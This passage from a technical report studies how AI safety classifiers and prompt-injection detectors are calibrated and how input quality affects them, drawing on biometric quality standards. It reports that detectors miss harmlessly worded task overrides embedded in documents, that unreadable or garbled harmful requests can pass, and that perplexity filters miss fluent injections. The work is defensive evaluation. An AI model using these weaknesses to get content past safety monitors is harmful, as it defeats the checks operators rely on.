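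Biswas gave the detectors the same instructions with and without a surrounding document to separate the effect of format from that of content. ProtectAI's average score for harmlessly worded task overrides fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when they were inside documents. The extra length did not cause the drop, since the instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of coherent text but 0.600 with the same amount of neutral padding. Prompt Guard scored these instructions close to zero in both formats, which suggests that it missed them because of their harmless wording. The two larger detectors missed exactly the same share of task overrides, but probably for different reasons.

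ProtectAI still failed after recalibration. Its scores for benign documents were so high that a 1% FPR required a threshold of almost 1, at which it missed 98% to 99% of the embedded attacks. A general-purpose language model prompted to act as a detector missed 80.5% of task overrides at its frozen threshold. However, its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of benign documents, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more attacks within the 1% FPR target.

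The three published detectors classified the attacks they missed as safe with an average confidence between 0.99 and 1.00. This is partly because their thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so any attack they missed had to have a very low score. But the missed attacks' average scores were even lower, about 0.001 to 0.007, so a system that deferred only uncertain inputs would probably have let them through.

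### Why a low calibration error can hide missed attacks

The larger Prompt Guard model had an ECE of 0.062 on documents with harmful text, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Both figures come from the same scores. The first is much lower because attacks made up only 7.2% of the test, which contained 60 attacks and 778 benign documents.

A detector that scored every input 0 would have an ECE of 0.072 on this test, because its predicted probability of harm would be wrong by only 7.2 percentage points overall. Its error on the attacks alone would be 1. Prompt Guard's ECE of 0.062 is barely better than this detector's, which would never flag anything. Biswas proves more generally that if *m* of *N* inputs are confidently missed attacks, they can add at most *m*/*N* to the pooled ECE. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, missing every attack would add at most 0.0001.

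However, the error on attacks alone compares every attack's score with 1, so it equals one minus their average score, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier can do badly on it. In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 inputs scoring 0.8 were harmful, as were 180 of 9,000 scoring 0.02. The ECE was zero, but the error on harmful inputs alone would be 0.34. The 0.907 shows that Prompt Guard gave attacks very low scores, which is what an operator needs to know, but it does not show how far its probabilities were from the true ones.

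The mix of harmful and benign inputs also complicates comparisons between test sets. Liu and colleagues measured the ECE of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on prompts from HarmBench, which are all harmful. WildGuard had a higher ECE on the OpenAI dataset (33.8%) than on the HarmBench prompts (6.3%). A guard that tends to answer "safe" will look much worse on a set with no safe prompts, even if input quality is the same.

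Liu and colleagues also tested calibration on ten chatbots' responses to a set of jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard's ECE ranged from 10.5% on Llama 2's responses to 49.4% on Solar's. A company may therefore need to retest its guard when it replaces the monitored model, even if users and policies stay the same. The chatbots differ in how often they comply with harmful requests as well as in writing style, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form either.

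WildGuard classified jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues found that guard models were generally overconfident, but overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of this ECE, because an F1 of 92.8% implies that at least 86.6% of verdicts were correct. The rest must come from correct verdicts that WildGuard gave with too little confidence, and a correction that lowered its confidence everywhere would worsen that underconfidence.

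The corrections that Liu and colleagues tried had mixed results. They fitted temperature scaling on XSTest and applied it to the other datasets, which had no separate calibration data. This changed each guard's average ECE on prompts by 2.2 points or less. Another method, contextual calibration, needs no labelled data. It runs the guard on a blank input and divides later probabilities by those for the blank. With the usual cut-off at 0.5, the corrected guard flags any input that scores higher than a blank one.

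Llama Guard 2 gave a blank prompt a 1.1% probability of being unsafe, so applying contextual calibration to it has the same effect on decisions as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.011. Contextual calibration reduced the guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts from 22.9% to 20.0%, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. The guard's bias on a blank prompt may be quite different from its bias on a long document or a badly transcribed question.

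## How biometrics measures sample quality and sets thresholds

Operators of fingerprint and face recognition systems also choose a threshold using one set of inputs and apply it to others, some of which are smudged, blurred or badly lit. They have measured input quality for more than two decades. According to *Fairness measures for biometric quality assessment* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced the first open-source tool for scoring fingerprint quality in 2004.

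A biometric system compares two samples, such as photographs of faces. The reference is the sample the system stored when a person enrolled, and the probe is the one it has just captured. A recogniser gives the pair a similarity score, and the pair counts as a match if the score is above the threshold. In a false match, the system accepts samples from two different people as coming from one person. In a false non-match, it rejects two samples from the same person.

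The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons that score above the threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons that do not. If one of 10,000 different-person comparisons produces a match, the FMR is 0.01%. If 20 of 1,000 same-person comparisons fail to match, the FNMR is 2%. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

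### Character, fidelity and utility

The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-1 covers quality for every type of biometric sample. Its current edition, *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 1* (2024), separates three meanings of "quality". Character comes from the physical features of the body part itself, so worn fingerprint ridges have poor character. Fidelity is how accurately the sample represents the body part, so a blurred photograph has low fidelity. Utility is the sample's effect on recognition performance, and it depends on character, fidelity and the recogniser.

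The distinction matters because it determines whether capturing the sample again will help.

| | Low fidelity | High fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Low character | Low utility. A new capture may help, but another body part is better if available. | Low utility. A new capture will not help, so use another body part. |
| High character | Utility is usually not high. A new capture or image enhancement can help. | High utility. |

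A quality score under the standard is a whole number from 0 to 100, and higher scores should mean higher utility. The score must predict performance measures such as the FMR and FNMR for comparisons with references collected under stated rules. It is not a probability, so a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance that the system will recognise the person. A separate code indicates that the quality algorithm failed to produce a score.

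Quality algorithms produce numbers on many different scales, and the standard gives two ways to convert them. One stretches the observed range evenly:

score = 100 × (*q* − min) / (max − min)

One method rescales an algorithm's outputs linearly to a range of 0 to 100, so if the outputs run from 20 to 70, an output of 45 becomes 50. The other uses an S-shaped curve, which spreads out the values around a chosen midpoint and squeezes those at the ends.

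Neither conversion makes scores from different algorithms equivalent. One algorithm might give a typical image a score of 60, while another gives 60 or higher only to the best tenth. ISO therefore also defines normalisation against a shared dataset, which replaces each score with its percentile rank, the share of images in the dataset that scored lower. The two scores of 60 would then become about 50 and 90. The rank still depends on the dataset, so nearly every photograph from a self-service kiosk might rank near the bottom of a collection of passport photographs, even if the recogniser handles most of the kiosk photographs well.

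The standard also requires each score to carry an identifier for the algorithm that produced it, and a new version that gives different results needs a new identifier. If someone compresses or shrinks an image, the quality algorithm should score it again.

The standard sets no minimum quality score. A single minimum would be hard to justify because the consequences of rejecting a sample vary so much. A passport office can ask for another photograph, and should if the first is poor, because the one it accepts may serve as the reference for years. But a forensic examiner may have only one fingerprint to work with.

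### NFIQ 2 and OFIQ

NFIQ 2, the successor to NIST's 2004 fingerprint tool, scores the quality of a greyscale fingerprint image from 0 to 100. As Grother (2021) describes in *NIST Quality Evaluations*, version 2.1 measures hand-designed features of the image and passes them to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The developers trained the model on results from commercial recognisers, including scores for same-person and different-person comparisons. Unlike a general measure of image sharpness, the score therefore reflects how real recognisers performed on such prints. The 2017 standard ISO/IEC 29794-4 adopted the method.

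The equivalent for faces, Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), is newer. It came out of a German-led project to develop an open-source tool for border control. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) lists the standards that the project had to take into account, including TR-03121, a technical guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), the standard for face images, names OFIQ as its reference implementation.

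OFIQ gives each photograph an overall score and a set of component scores. Some components concern the capture, such as sharpness, exposure and compression. Others concern the person, such as whether the eyes are open and which way the head is turned. The component scores show what to fix. *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) gives the example of a passport photograph with the head turned 20 degrees. The capture software could prompt the person to face forward, which it couldn't do from an overall score of 35 alone.

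Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reported in 2026 that eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border and migration databases, had not yet connected OFIQ to its systems but planned to make it available for them. OFIQ version 2, due in 2027, should improve the check for underexposure, which can affect results for people with darker skin, and add a check for motion blur.

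### The error-versus-discard test

A quality score is useful only if low scores identify the samples on which recognition fails. The standard test is the error-versus-discard curve. The tester fixes the recogniser's threshold, discards the samples with the lowest quality scores, and measures how the error rate among the rest changes.

Suppose 1,000 same-person comparisons include 20 false non-matches, a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 2%. If the 100 comparisons with the lowest quality scores include 12 of the 20, discarding them leaves 8 failures in 900 comparisons, or 0.89%. Discarding 100 comparisons at random would remove about two failures and leave the FNMR at about 2%. A perfect quality measure would give the 20 failures the lowest scores, and discarding those 20 comparisons would reduce the FNMR to zero.

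Yang's slides give an example of eight photographs with quality scores of 97, 94, 74, 68, 57, 32, 29 and 27. The three that scored 74, 32 and 27 fail to match.

| Photographs discarded | Failures left | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| 27 | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| 27 and 29 | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| 27, 29 and 32 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |

The FNMR rises at the second step because that step discards a recognisable photograph, the one that scored 29. The photograph that scored 74 but failed to match is a worse problem for an operator, who would have to discard six of the eight photographs to remove it.

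NIST runs this test continuously on algorithms that companies submit. The test, described in NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, compares webcam photographs from border crossings with high-quality photographs like those in visa applications. NIST sets the threshold so that the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 1% across 15 accurate recognisers, then discards the 1% or 5% of webcam photographs with the lowest quality scores. If the scores were perfect, discarding 1% would remove every false non-match.

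Actual algorithms fall well short of that. The biometrics company Daon advertises in *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST* that its algorithm reduced the FNMR from 1% to 0.30% when NIST discarded 5% of images, the best result among 56 algorithms. In 10,000 comparisons, that would mean discarding 500, of which about 71 would have failed and about 429, or roughly six in seven, would have matched.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to the discarded samples. In the example of 1,000 comparisons, the measured FNMR falls from 2% to 0.89%. But if the operator turns away the 100 people whose samples it discards, 108 people fail to get through instead of 20. If all 100 can provide a new sample, and the new samples fail at the same 0.89% rate, about nine people fail in total.

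The curve also depends on the images. NIST's harder test uses photographs from kiosks, which include a higher share of very poor images, and discards 20% of the photographs. Yang reports that algorithms perform worse on the kiosk images than on the webcam photographs. The algorithms are also better at finding the very worst images than moderately bad ones, since the relative improvement is larger when NIST sets the initial FNMR at 0.5% than at 5%. Progress has been slow. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reported in September 2025 that companies had submitted some of the best algorithms several years earlier.

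### Why a measure can suit one recogniser and fail another

*Quality Measures in Biometric Systems* (Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and Ortega-Garcia, 2012) gives the example of two face recognisers, one sensitive to changes in lighting and one insensitive. A lighting measure helps predict the sensitive recogniser's failures but is useless for the insensitive one. In the discard test, the 100 worst-lit photographs might contain 12 of the sensitive recogniser's 20 failures, but only two of the insensitive one's 20, as many as a random 100 would. Discarding them would leave the insensitive recogniser's FNMR at 2%.

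The same fingerprint image can have low utility for one recognition method and high utility for another. Many recognisers compare minutiae, the points where ridges end or split. A print with few minutiae is a poor sample for them, but ISO notes that it may work well for a recogniser that compares the overall pattern. Human judgements of quality also don't hold for every recogniser. A person may prefer a sharp photograph to a soft one, but the difference doesn't affect a recogniser that uses only coarse detail.

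Researchers for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested OFIQ with 16 commercial face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the systems accurately matched faces to which OFIQ had given very low scores, and that filtering by OFIQ score did not substantially reduce errors. In some cases, taking another photograph did not significantly improve quality either. However, the researchers thought OFIQ could help choose the best of several images.

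Christoph Busch, a scientist on the OFIQ project, disagreed. According to Biometric Update, he argued that the dataset's size and the choice of recognition systems made the study less relevant to OFIQ's intended users. He also said that OFIQ was the best algorithm in NIST's tests for predicting low recognition scores. Both findings could be correct, because a tool can be the best available at ranking photographs and still be of little benefit if modern recognisers fail on very few of them.

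OFIQ also examines only one sample, while recognition depends on two. In Grother's slides, a face turned 30 degrees from the camera matches well with a reference turned 35 degrees, because the similarity score depends on the difference between the angles. The same photograph could fail against a reference that faces forward. When the eyes are partly covered, the worse of the two images matters most. Grother still recommends testing quality algorithms on single images, because an official who takes a passport photograph has nothing to compare it with.

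Wayman (2021), in work for DHS on face images, found that the best quality metric depended on whether the goal was to predict false matches, false non-matches or the trade-off between them. The same probably applies to safety classifiers, so a measure that predicts which inputs will cause false alarms may not predict which harmful inputs the classifier will miss.

### Why operators fix the false match rate

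Biometric operators usually choose a target false match rate (FMR), set the threshold to meet it, and accept the resulting false non-match rate (FNMR). At a door or a login screen, a false match lets in the wrong person, while a false non-match is usually an inconvenience that a second attempt can fix.

The FMR is also much easier to measure. Suppose a tester has one reference and one probe from each of 1,000 people. That gives 1,000 same-person comparisons. Comparing each probe with everyone else's reference gives 999,000 different-person comparisons without collecting more samples. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, about 100 of them would be false matches, enough for a reasonable estimate. Each person appears in many of these comparisons, so they are not independent, and the estimate is less certain than it would be if they were.

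A search through a database needs a far stricter threshold than a one-to-one check. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a search of 1.6 million photographs would return about 160 false matches. Testers therefore use the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people outside the database that return at least one match. If comparisons were independent, keeping this rate at 0.3% in a database of that size would require an FMR of roughly 1 in 530 million for each comparison.

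In a talk on why to measure quality, Grother (2021) showed how such a threshold affects four recognisers. The table gives the share of searches that missed the right person, first without a threshold and then with one set for a 0.3% false positive identification rate.

| Recogniser | Right person not ranked first | Right person not ranked first, or score too low |
|---|---|---|
| NTechLab-010 | 0.17% | 0.50% |
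| Canon-000 | 0.21% | 1.24% |
| Paravision-007 | 0.24% | 0.72% |
| NEC-004 | 0.29% | 0.39% |

The NEC recogniser was the worst of the four at ranking but missed the fewest people once the threshold was applied. Good ranking did not guarantee good results at a strict threshold, which was also true of the jailbreak detectors that had a high AUROC but caught few attacks.

### Why a vendor's threshold needs a local check

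A vendor may supply a threshold that gave a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 in its own tests, but the rate may differ for other people and cameras. False matches are more common between people who look alike, so the FMR depends on who is being compared as well as on the recogniser.

In a 2019 NIST study of 189 face recognition algorithms, false positive rates were generally higher for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*. Algorithms developed in Asia did not have such a large gap between Asian and white faces, so training data is a plausible cause.

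According to the Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, algorithms produced false match rates (FMRs) up to 100 times the baseline for photographs of people from East Africa. If the baseline were 1 in 10,000, that would mean 1 in 100. At the same threshold, one algorithm had an FMR of 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women.

The association, which represents the security industry, stresses that outside Somalia nearly all comparisons between countries gave FMRs below 1%. But 1% is 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000, so an FMR below 1% may still be too high for an operator who needs the stricter rate.

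Error rates also depend on the source of the images. In Grother's slides, photographs in which the face is small raise both error rates, and glasses can cause false positives. Underexposed photographs raise the FNMR, probably by different amounts for different demographic groups. Poor image quality can therefore be mistaken for a demographic effect, or add to one. Sirotin (2021) pairs the lightness of a person's face with the camera's dynamic range, colour balance and illumination, any of which an operator might be able to improve.

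To check a threshold locally, an operator can compare photographs of different people taken with its own cameras and count the false matches. The people should resemble those who will use the system. Random pairs are too easy a test if most of them differ in age, sex and ancestry, because an impostor is likely to pick a target who looks similar. Checking the FNMR requires repeated photographs of the same people.

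### NIST's rules for logging in

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set rules for biometric logins to US government services. A draft of this edition lowered the maximum false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The final edition requires a fixed threshold and says that varying it by demographic group is not feasible.

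An operator that uses one threshold and wants every group to meet the same FMR limit has to set the threshold for the group with the highest FMR. Everyone else then faces a stricter threshold than their group needs, which causes more false non-matches. If the operator sets the threshold on the average FMR instead, it has to accept that some groups exceed the limit.

The guidelines also limit retries, because each attempt gives an impostor another chance of a false match. After five consecutive failures, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must disable biometric login and offer another method if one is already available. The limits double to 10 and 100 if the system can detect fakes such as printed photographs and masks. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, 50 independent attempts would give an impostor about a 0.5% chance of getting in, and 100 would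 give about 1%. Attempts by the same impostor are not independent, so someone who closely resembles the account holder could have a much better chance.

### When poor images resemble one another

Blur and bad lighting usually remove the details that make two photographs of one person look alike. Similarity scores then fall, which raises the false non-match rate (FNMR) and should, if anything, lower the false match rate (FMR). But some poor images raise similarity scores instead, which raises the FMR.

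In a presentation on face quality, Grother notes that some recognisers produce false matches from saturated images, which are so overexposed that parts of the face turn white. This is probably because overexposure removes the features that distinguish people, and the recogniser matches the similar pale ovals that remain. Grother calls the evidence for these false matches anecdotal and does not say how often they occur.

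An invented example shows how an average can hide such an effect. Suppose 2% of images are overexposed, and 5% of comparisons between two overexposed images of different people produce a false match. Only 0.04% of random pairs contain two overexposed images, so they add just 0.002 percentage points to the FMR. Now suppose an overly bright lamp at one border gate overexposes every probe there. Then 2% of the gate's comparisons involve two overexposed images, and these alone produce an FMR of 0.1%, ten times a target of 1 in 10,000. The system's overall figures may hardly change.

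It is hard to test whether a quality score predicts false matches, because most of them happen when two people look alike. Grother gives the example of two sisters whose photographs were both of high quality, so discarding poor images would not prevent the match. NIST therefore judges quality algorithms by how well they predict false non-matches. ISO defines a discard test for false matches, but a score that passes NIST's test has not been shown to predict false matches. Sirotin lists the effect of quality on comparison scores between different people as an open question.

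### What operators do with poor samples

The simplest response to a poor sample is to capture another. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues describe a policy of up to three attempts, with advice to the person after each. This works best when the software checks quality immediately. ISO points out that if an office finds the fault hours or days later, the person has to come back, which adds expense. Quality scores can also help an operator find a faulty site. If one desk at a licensing office keeps producing worse photographs than the others, its camera or lighting may need attention.

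ISO also allows a system to process poor samples with a different algorithm or threshold. Wayman (2022) explored this for DHS by grouping face comparisons by the difference in head angle and plotting each group's error rates. An operator could then choose a threshold for each comparison. This would conflict with a literal reading of NIST's login rules, which require one fixed threshold, but those rules don't cover the government identity databases Wayman was working on.

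Another option is to rely on a different body part. Alonso-Fernandez, Fierrez and colleagues (2010), in *Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics*, tested this with faces from two cameras and fingerprints from two kinds of sensor. Their system used quality measurements to identify which device had produced a sample, then converted the sample's similarity score with a formula fitted for that device. This put scores from all the devices on a common scale, so the system could add them. It could also leave out a low-quality sample and base its decision on the rest.

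Leaving out poor samples cut the equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are equal) by about 25%. The system needed other evidence for this to work. If a system has only one photograph and leaves it out, it must request another, use a different method such as a password, or pass the case to a person.

If none of these works, the operator should record a failure to acquire, or a failure to enrol if the person was registering for the first time. ISO counts both among the measures of a system's performance. Without them, an operator could make the FNMR look better simply by discarding more samples. If *A* is the share of genuine users whose samples the system cannot use, the share who fail overall is

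*A* + (1 − *A*) × FNMR

In the earlier example, *A* is 10% and the FNMR is 0.89%, so 10.8% of genuine users fail if they get no second attempt. An operator who reported only the FNMR would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 12. For people with worn fingerprints, the failure may be permanent, because a new capture cannot restore the ridges.

### What carries over to safety classifiers

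Applied to a safety classifier, utility means that a quality measure should predict that classifier's errors, so operators should test the measure again when they replace the classifier. To run the discard test, an operator can fix the threshold, remove the benign inputs with the lowest quality scores, and check whether the false positive rate falls faster than it would with random removal. The same test on harmful inputs shows whether the measure predicts misses.

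The difference between character and fidelity is useful too. A garbled transcript of a clear question has low fidelity, and a better recording could fix it. A question that is ambiguous in the user's own words is closer to low character. Transcribing it again won't remove the ambiguity, so the classifier needs more context.

However, labels for safety classifiers are less dependable than those in biometrics. Whether a question about a virus is harmful depends on rules that a company may rewrite, as Anthropic did for biology, whereas no policy can change whether two photographs show the same person. A biometric tester also normally knows who was in front of the camera, even when the photograph is bad, but a safety team that sees more errors on poor inputs has to check whether its reviewers could judge those inputs reliably.

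Biometric testers can compare each volunteer's sample with everyone else's, so a thousand volunteers provide almost a million impostor comparisons. That leaves plenty in each group when testers sort them by image quality. A safety team cannot produce test cases by pairing up its data in this way. It has plenty of benign prompts, so it can measure false positives on misspelt or transcribed text. But harmful prompts are scarce, and the team needs a separate set for each level of input quality. Artificially adding typing errors to known attacks would help, although real attackers may write differently.

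Recapture relies on a cooperative user. A traveller at a passport gate wants to be recognised and will take off their glasses when asked. Most chatbot users would also rephrase a question or repeat a sentence, so asking them could prevent many false alarms. A person with a harmful request has no reason to make it clearer, and asking them to try again gives them another chance to get past the classifier. For such people, watchlist searches are a closer comparison than passport gates, because people on a watchlist benefit if the system fails to recognise them.

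The two fields also limit different errors. At a passport gate, the operator limits false matches, the dangerous error, and lets the number of wrongly rejected travellers vary. An AI company that sets its threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate limits how many harmless requests are flagged and lets the number of missed attacks vary. A face too blurred to recognise usually gets a low similarity score, which keeps the gate shut, whereas a harmful request that a safety classifier cannot read may get a low score and go through.

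## Measuring the quality of an input to a safety classifier

Safety classifiers have no standard input quality scores like those for face and fingerprint systems. An operator can compute many measures from a prompt, recording or image before the classifier decides, but engineers developed most of them for other purposes, such as filtering training data. The table lists the main candidates.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What it mistakes for poor quality |
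|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling-error rate | Typing slips, errors in scanned text | Wrong words that are correctly spelt | Names, slang, code |
| Language-identification confidence | Garbled text, unexpected languages | Light damage to a long text | Short messages, mixed languages |
| Tokens per word | Broken words, unusual characters | Wrong but common words | Technical terms, some languages |
| Perplexity | Random characters, scrambled text | Fluent errors, ambiguity | Dialect, code, mathematics |
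| Speech or text recognition confidence | Noise, faint print | Fluent invented text | Rare names and terms |
| Length and share read | Risk of dilution, truncation | Where the harmful passage is | Tasks that need long documents |
| Image sharpness | Blur | Glare, cropping | Plain walls, empty skies |
| Distance from the calibration set | Unfamiliar inputs of any kind | Small changes that reverse the meaning | New topics |

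A spelling check is of little use on speech transcripts because speech recognisers mostly produce real words. In the badly typed version of the earlier question about cleaning products, five of the seven words are not in a dictionary, an error rate of 71%. The speech transcript has an error rate of zero, even though it is the version in which "never" became "ever".

Truncation is easy to measure exactly. A classifier that reads at most 8,000 tokens reads 40% of a 20,000-token input. But, as with the guard that read only the first 256 tokens, that percentage does not measure how much evidence the classifier missed.

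A common way to measure image sharpness is to compare each pixel's brightness with that of its neighbours, because sharp edges produce large differences. A clear photograph of an empty sky has few edges, so it can score as low as a blurred one. Random noise from a camera's sensor can make a poor photograph seem sharp.

### Language, tokens and perplexity

Teams that build training data for language models already filter text by language-identification confidence. *FineWeb2* (2025) notes that this confidence often correlates with how noisy a document is. Because typical confidence differs between languages, *FineWeb2* sets each language's cutoff one standard deviation below that language's median confidence, but always between 0.3 and 0.9.

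The language of a chat message is harder to identify than that of a web document because chat messages are often short. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, tested GlotLID, a widely used language identifier. It gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but 0.31 for single words, and it labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. *DIVERS-Bench* (2025) found that identifiers perform well on clean text but poorly on noisy, informal and mixed-language text.

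Low confidence can also reflect how people normally write. *EuskañolDS* (2025) found sentences that mix Basque and Spanish by searching for text that a language identifier labelled with less than 90% confidence. An operator who treated such text as damaged would set aside the ordinary messages of bilingual users.

Tokens per word can reveal words that typing errors have broken up. In one example from Altıntaş and colleagues, removing the space from the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("number of days") made one tokenizer split it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". But the measure can only be compared between texts split by the same tokenizer. The byte-reading model used the most tokens per word, yet it was one of the most robust.

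The same tests included Unicode styling, such as letters inside circles, which an operator could count directly. Styling lowered accuracy by 53% on average relative to plain text, compared with 15% for ordinary noise in English. It lowered accuracy by only 11% for a model whose tokenizer converts styled letters to plain ones.

Perplexity, which one of the jailbreak detectors used, comes from the probabilities that a language model gives to a text's tokens. If the *i*-th of *n* tokens has probability *p*ᵢ, then

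perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured how perplexity changes when a text's form changes but its meaning stays the same.

| Version of the text | Perplexity relative to the standard American original |
|---|---|
| Singaporean English | 4.92 |
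| Random characters inserted at a 5% rate | 4.41 |
| Indian English | 3.99 |
| African American English | 3.13 |
| 5% of characters replaced at random | 3.08 |
| Alternating capital and small letters | 0.73 |
| Translation into Khmer | 0.24 |

A perplexity cutoff that caught the typical text with inserted characters would also catch the typical text in Singaporean English. A program generated these dialect versions by applying rules, which may have exaggerated the effect. But tweets people wrote in African American English had 2.89 times the perplexity of human rewrites in standard English, more than the 2.33 for random replacement. The figures for alternating capitals and Khmer are low, probably because words split into many small tokens and the later tokens in a word are easy to predict.

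Token count and perplexity can also rank inputs differently. The Singaporean and Indian versions took fewer tokens than the originals, so ranking by token count would have put them above standard English in quality.

A team at Google DeepMind tested perplexity as a filter for prompt injection in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The filter worked extremely well on attacks made of unreadable strings and poorly on attacks in readable language. The team warned that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and could cause many false positives.

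Separate cutoffs for each language reduce this problem but do not remove it. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes a collection of training text in Indian languages, set each language's cutoff at the 80th percentile of a clean sample, which rejects a fifth of that sample. It then raised some cutoffs by hand because the filter was flagging good text. Perplexity can also miss inputs that are fluent but unclear. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) found that perplexity was not a reliable signal of ambiguous sentences.

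An operator can measure an input's distance from the calibration set by converting each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finding the most similar calibration examples. Yang's dialect study suggests that this distance would mostly reflect topic, and would change much less with dialect or typing errors. On a scale where identical texts score 1, tweets with 5% of their characters replaced scored 0.956 against the originals, versions in African American English scored 0.92, and unrelated texts scored 0.41.

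### Confidence in speech recognition

A speech recogniser's confidence can be high even when its transcript is wrong, so it is not a reliable measure of transcript quality on its own. OpenAI's Whisper sometimes invents fluent text that nobody spoke. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) explains that Whisper often gives this text high confidence and the audio a low probability of containing no speech, so the text passes its built-in filter.

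In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect invented text from the values that this filter uses. Its F1 was 23.6%. Flagging every transcript would have given about 38%, since 24% of them contained inventions. A small network that read Whisper's internal states reached an F1 of 62% and an AUROC of 0.85 on test recordings. The inventions that this network and two other kinds of detector all missed were almost always single words such as "was", and one small word can matter a lot to a safety classifier.

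Measuring background noise helps calibration only a little. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) added noise to clean recordings in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*. When the noise was much louder than the speech, 11.1% of Whisper's tokens were wrong but had a confidence above 0.7. Adjusting confidence for the noise level lowered the expected calibration error only from 0.086 to 0.082. A learned correction that also used details of each token lowered it to 0.036, but hardly improved the separation of right tokens from wrong ones.

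### One unreadable line on a clear page

A quality score for a whole input can hide damage to the one part that matters. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, studied a phone app that photographs a prescription, reads the text and lists the medicines. The app prompts the user to take another photograph if the text recogniser's confidence, averaged over all the characters on the page, is below 0.87.

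Suppose a photographed page has 600 characters. The clinic's name, address and other printed text make up 570 of them, with a confidence of 0.98. The handwritten line naming the medicine makes up the other 30, with a confidence of 0.10. The average confidence is 0.94, so the photograph passes. If the recogniser reads the handwritten line as blank, the average is even more misleading, because the line adds no characters and cannot lower it.

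The app found no prescription line in 15 of the study's 49 photographs, yet 11 of those 15 passed the check. Jayaraman compared the page average with a simpler rule that accepts a photograph if the app finds at least one prescription line. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Rule | Photographs accepted | Accepted, but medicine unreadable | Readable photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
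| Page average of at least 0.87 | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| At least one prescription line found | 34 | 7 | 0 |

The evidence for the simpler rule is weak. The photographs show only 15 invented prescriptions, one person did all the handwriting, and Jayaraman designed the rule after examining the results. The confidence intervals for both improvements reach zero.

The study also shows how a quality cutoff can become outdated. Jayaraman later replaced the app's reading system with a much better one but kept the 0.87 cutoff. The new system found 20 of 45 handwritten medicine entries with the cutoff and 41 without it. It could use most of the rejected photographs, but the confidence score still came from the old text recogniser.

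A quality measure computed over a whole input can likewise miss a garbled request inside a long, clean document. The input could instead be divided into short windows and the measure computed in each, as the Gemini team suggests for perplexity. But longer inputs have more windows, so the worst window tends to score worse by chance, just as a probe's maximum over tokens tends to rise with length. The cutoff would therefore have to depend on length. A harmful request can also be anywhere in the input, so there is no recognisable line to check, as there is in a prescription.

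*From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) found a similar weakness in averages when predicting whether language models would misread idioms and metaphors. For several larger models, a predictor based on the input's average likelihood detected none of the errors on some datasets. Adding other measures, including how unlikely the sentence's most surprising token was, improved the results substantially. Measures focused on the idiom itself further improved predictions for larger models, but people had to mark where the idiom was.

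### Learning to predict the classifier's mistakes

The closest match to biometric utility is a measure trained on the classifier's own mistakes, much as NFIQ 2 was trained on results from fingerprint recognisers. The classifier's confidence is not a good substitute. *AISA* (2026), which describes a system for coding accident reports from highway construction, combined the confidence of several classifiers into a score for how well a report was written, but found that the score mainly measured how close the classifiers' outputs were to 0 or 1.

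In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard model's decision is right. They designed the method for services whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading users' inputs. These models receive the text and the guard's verdict, but not its score or internal state. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes another method of this kind.

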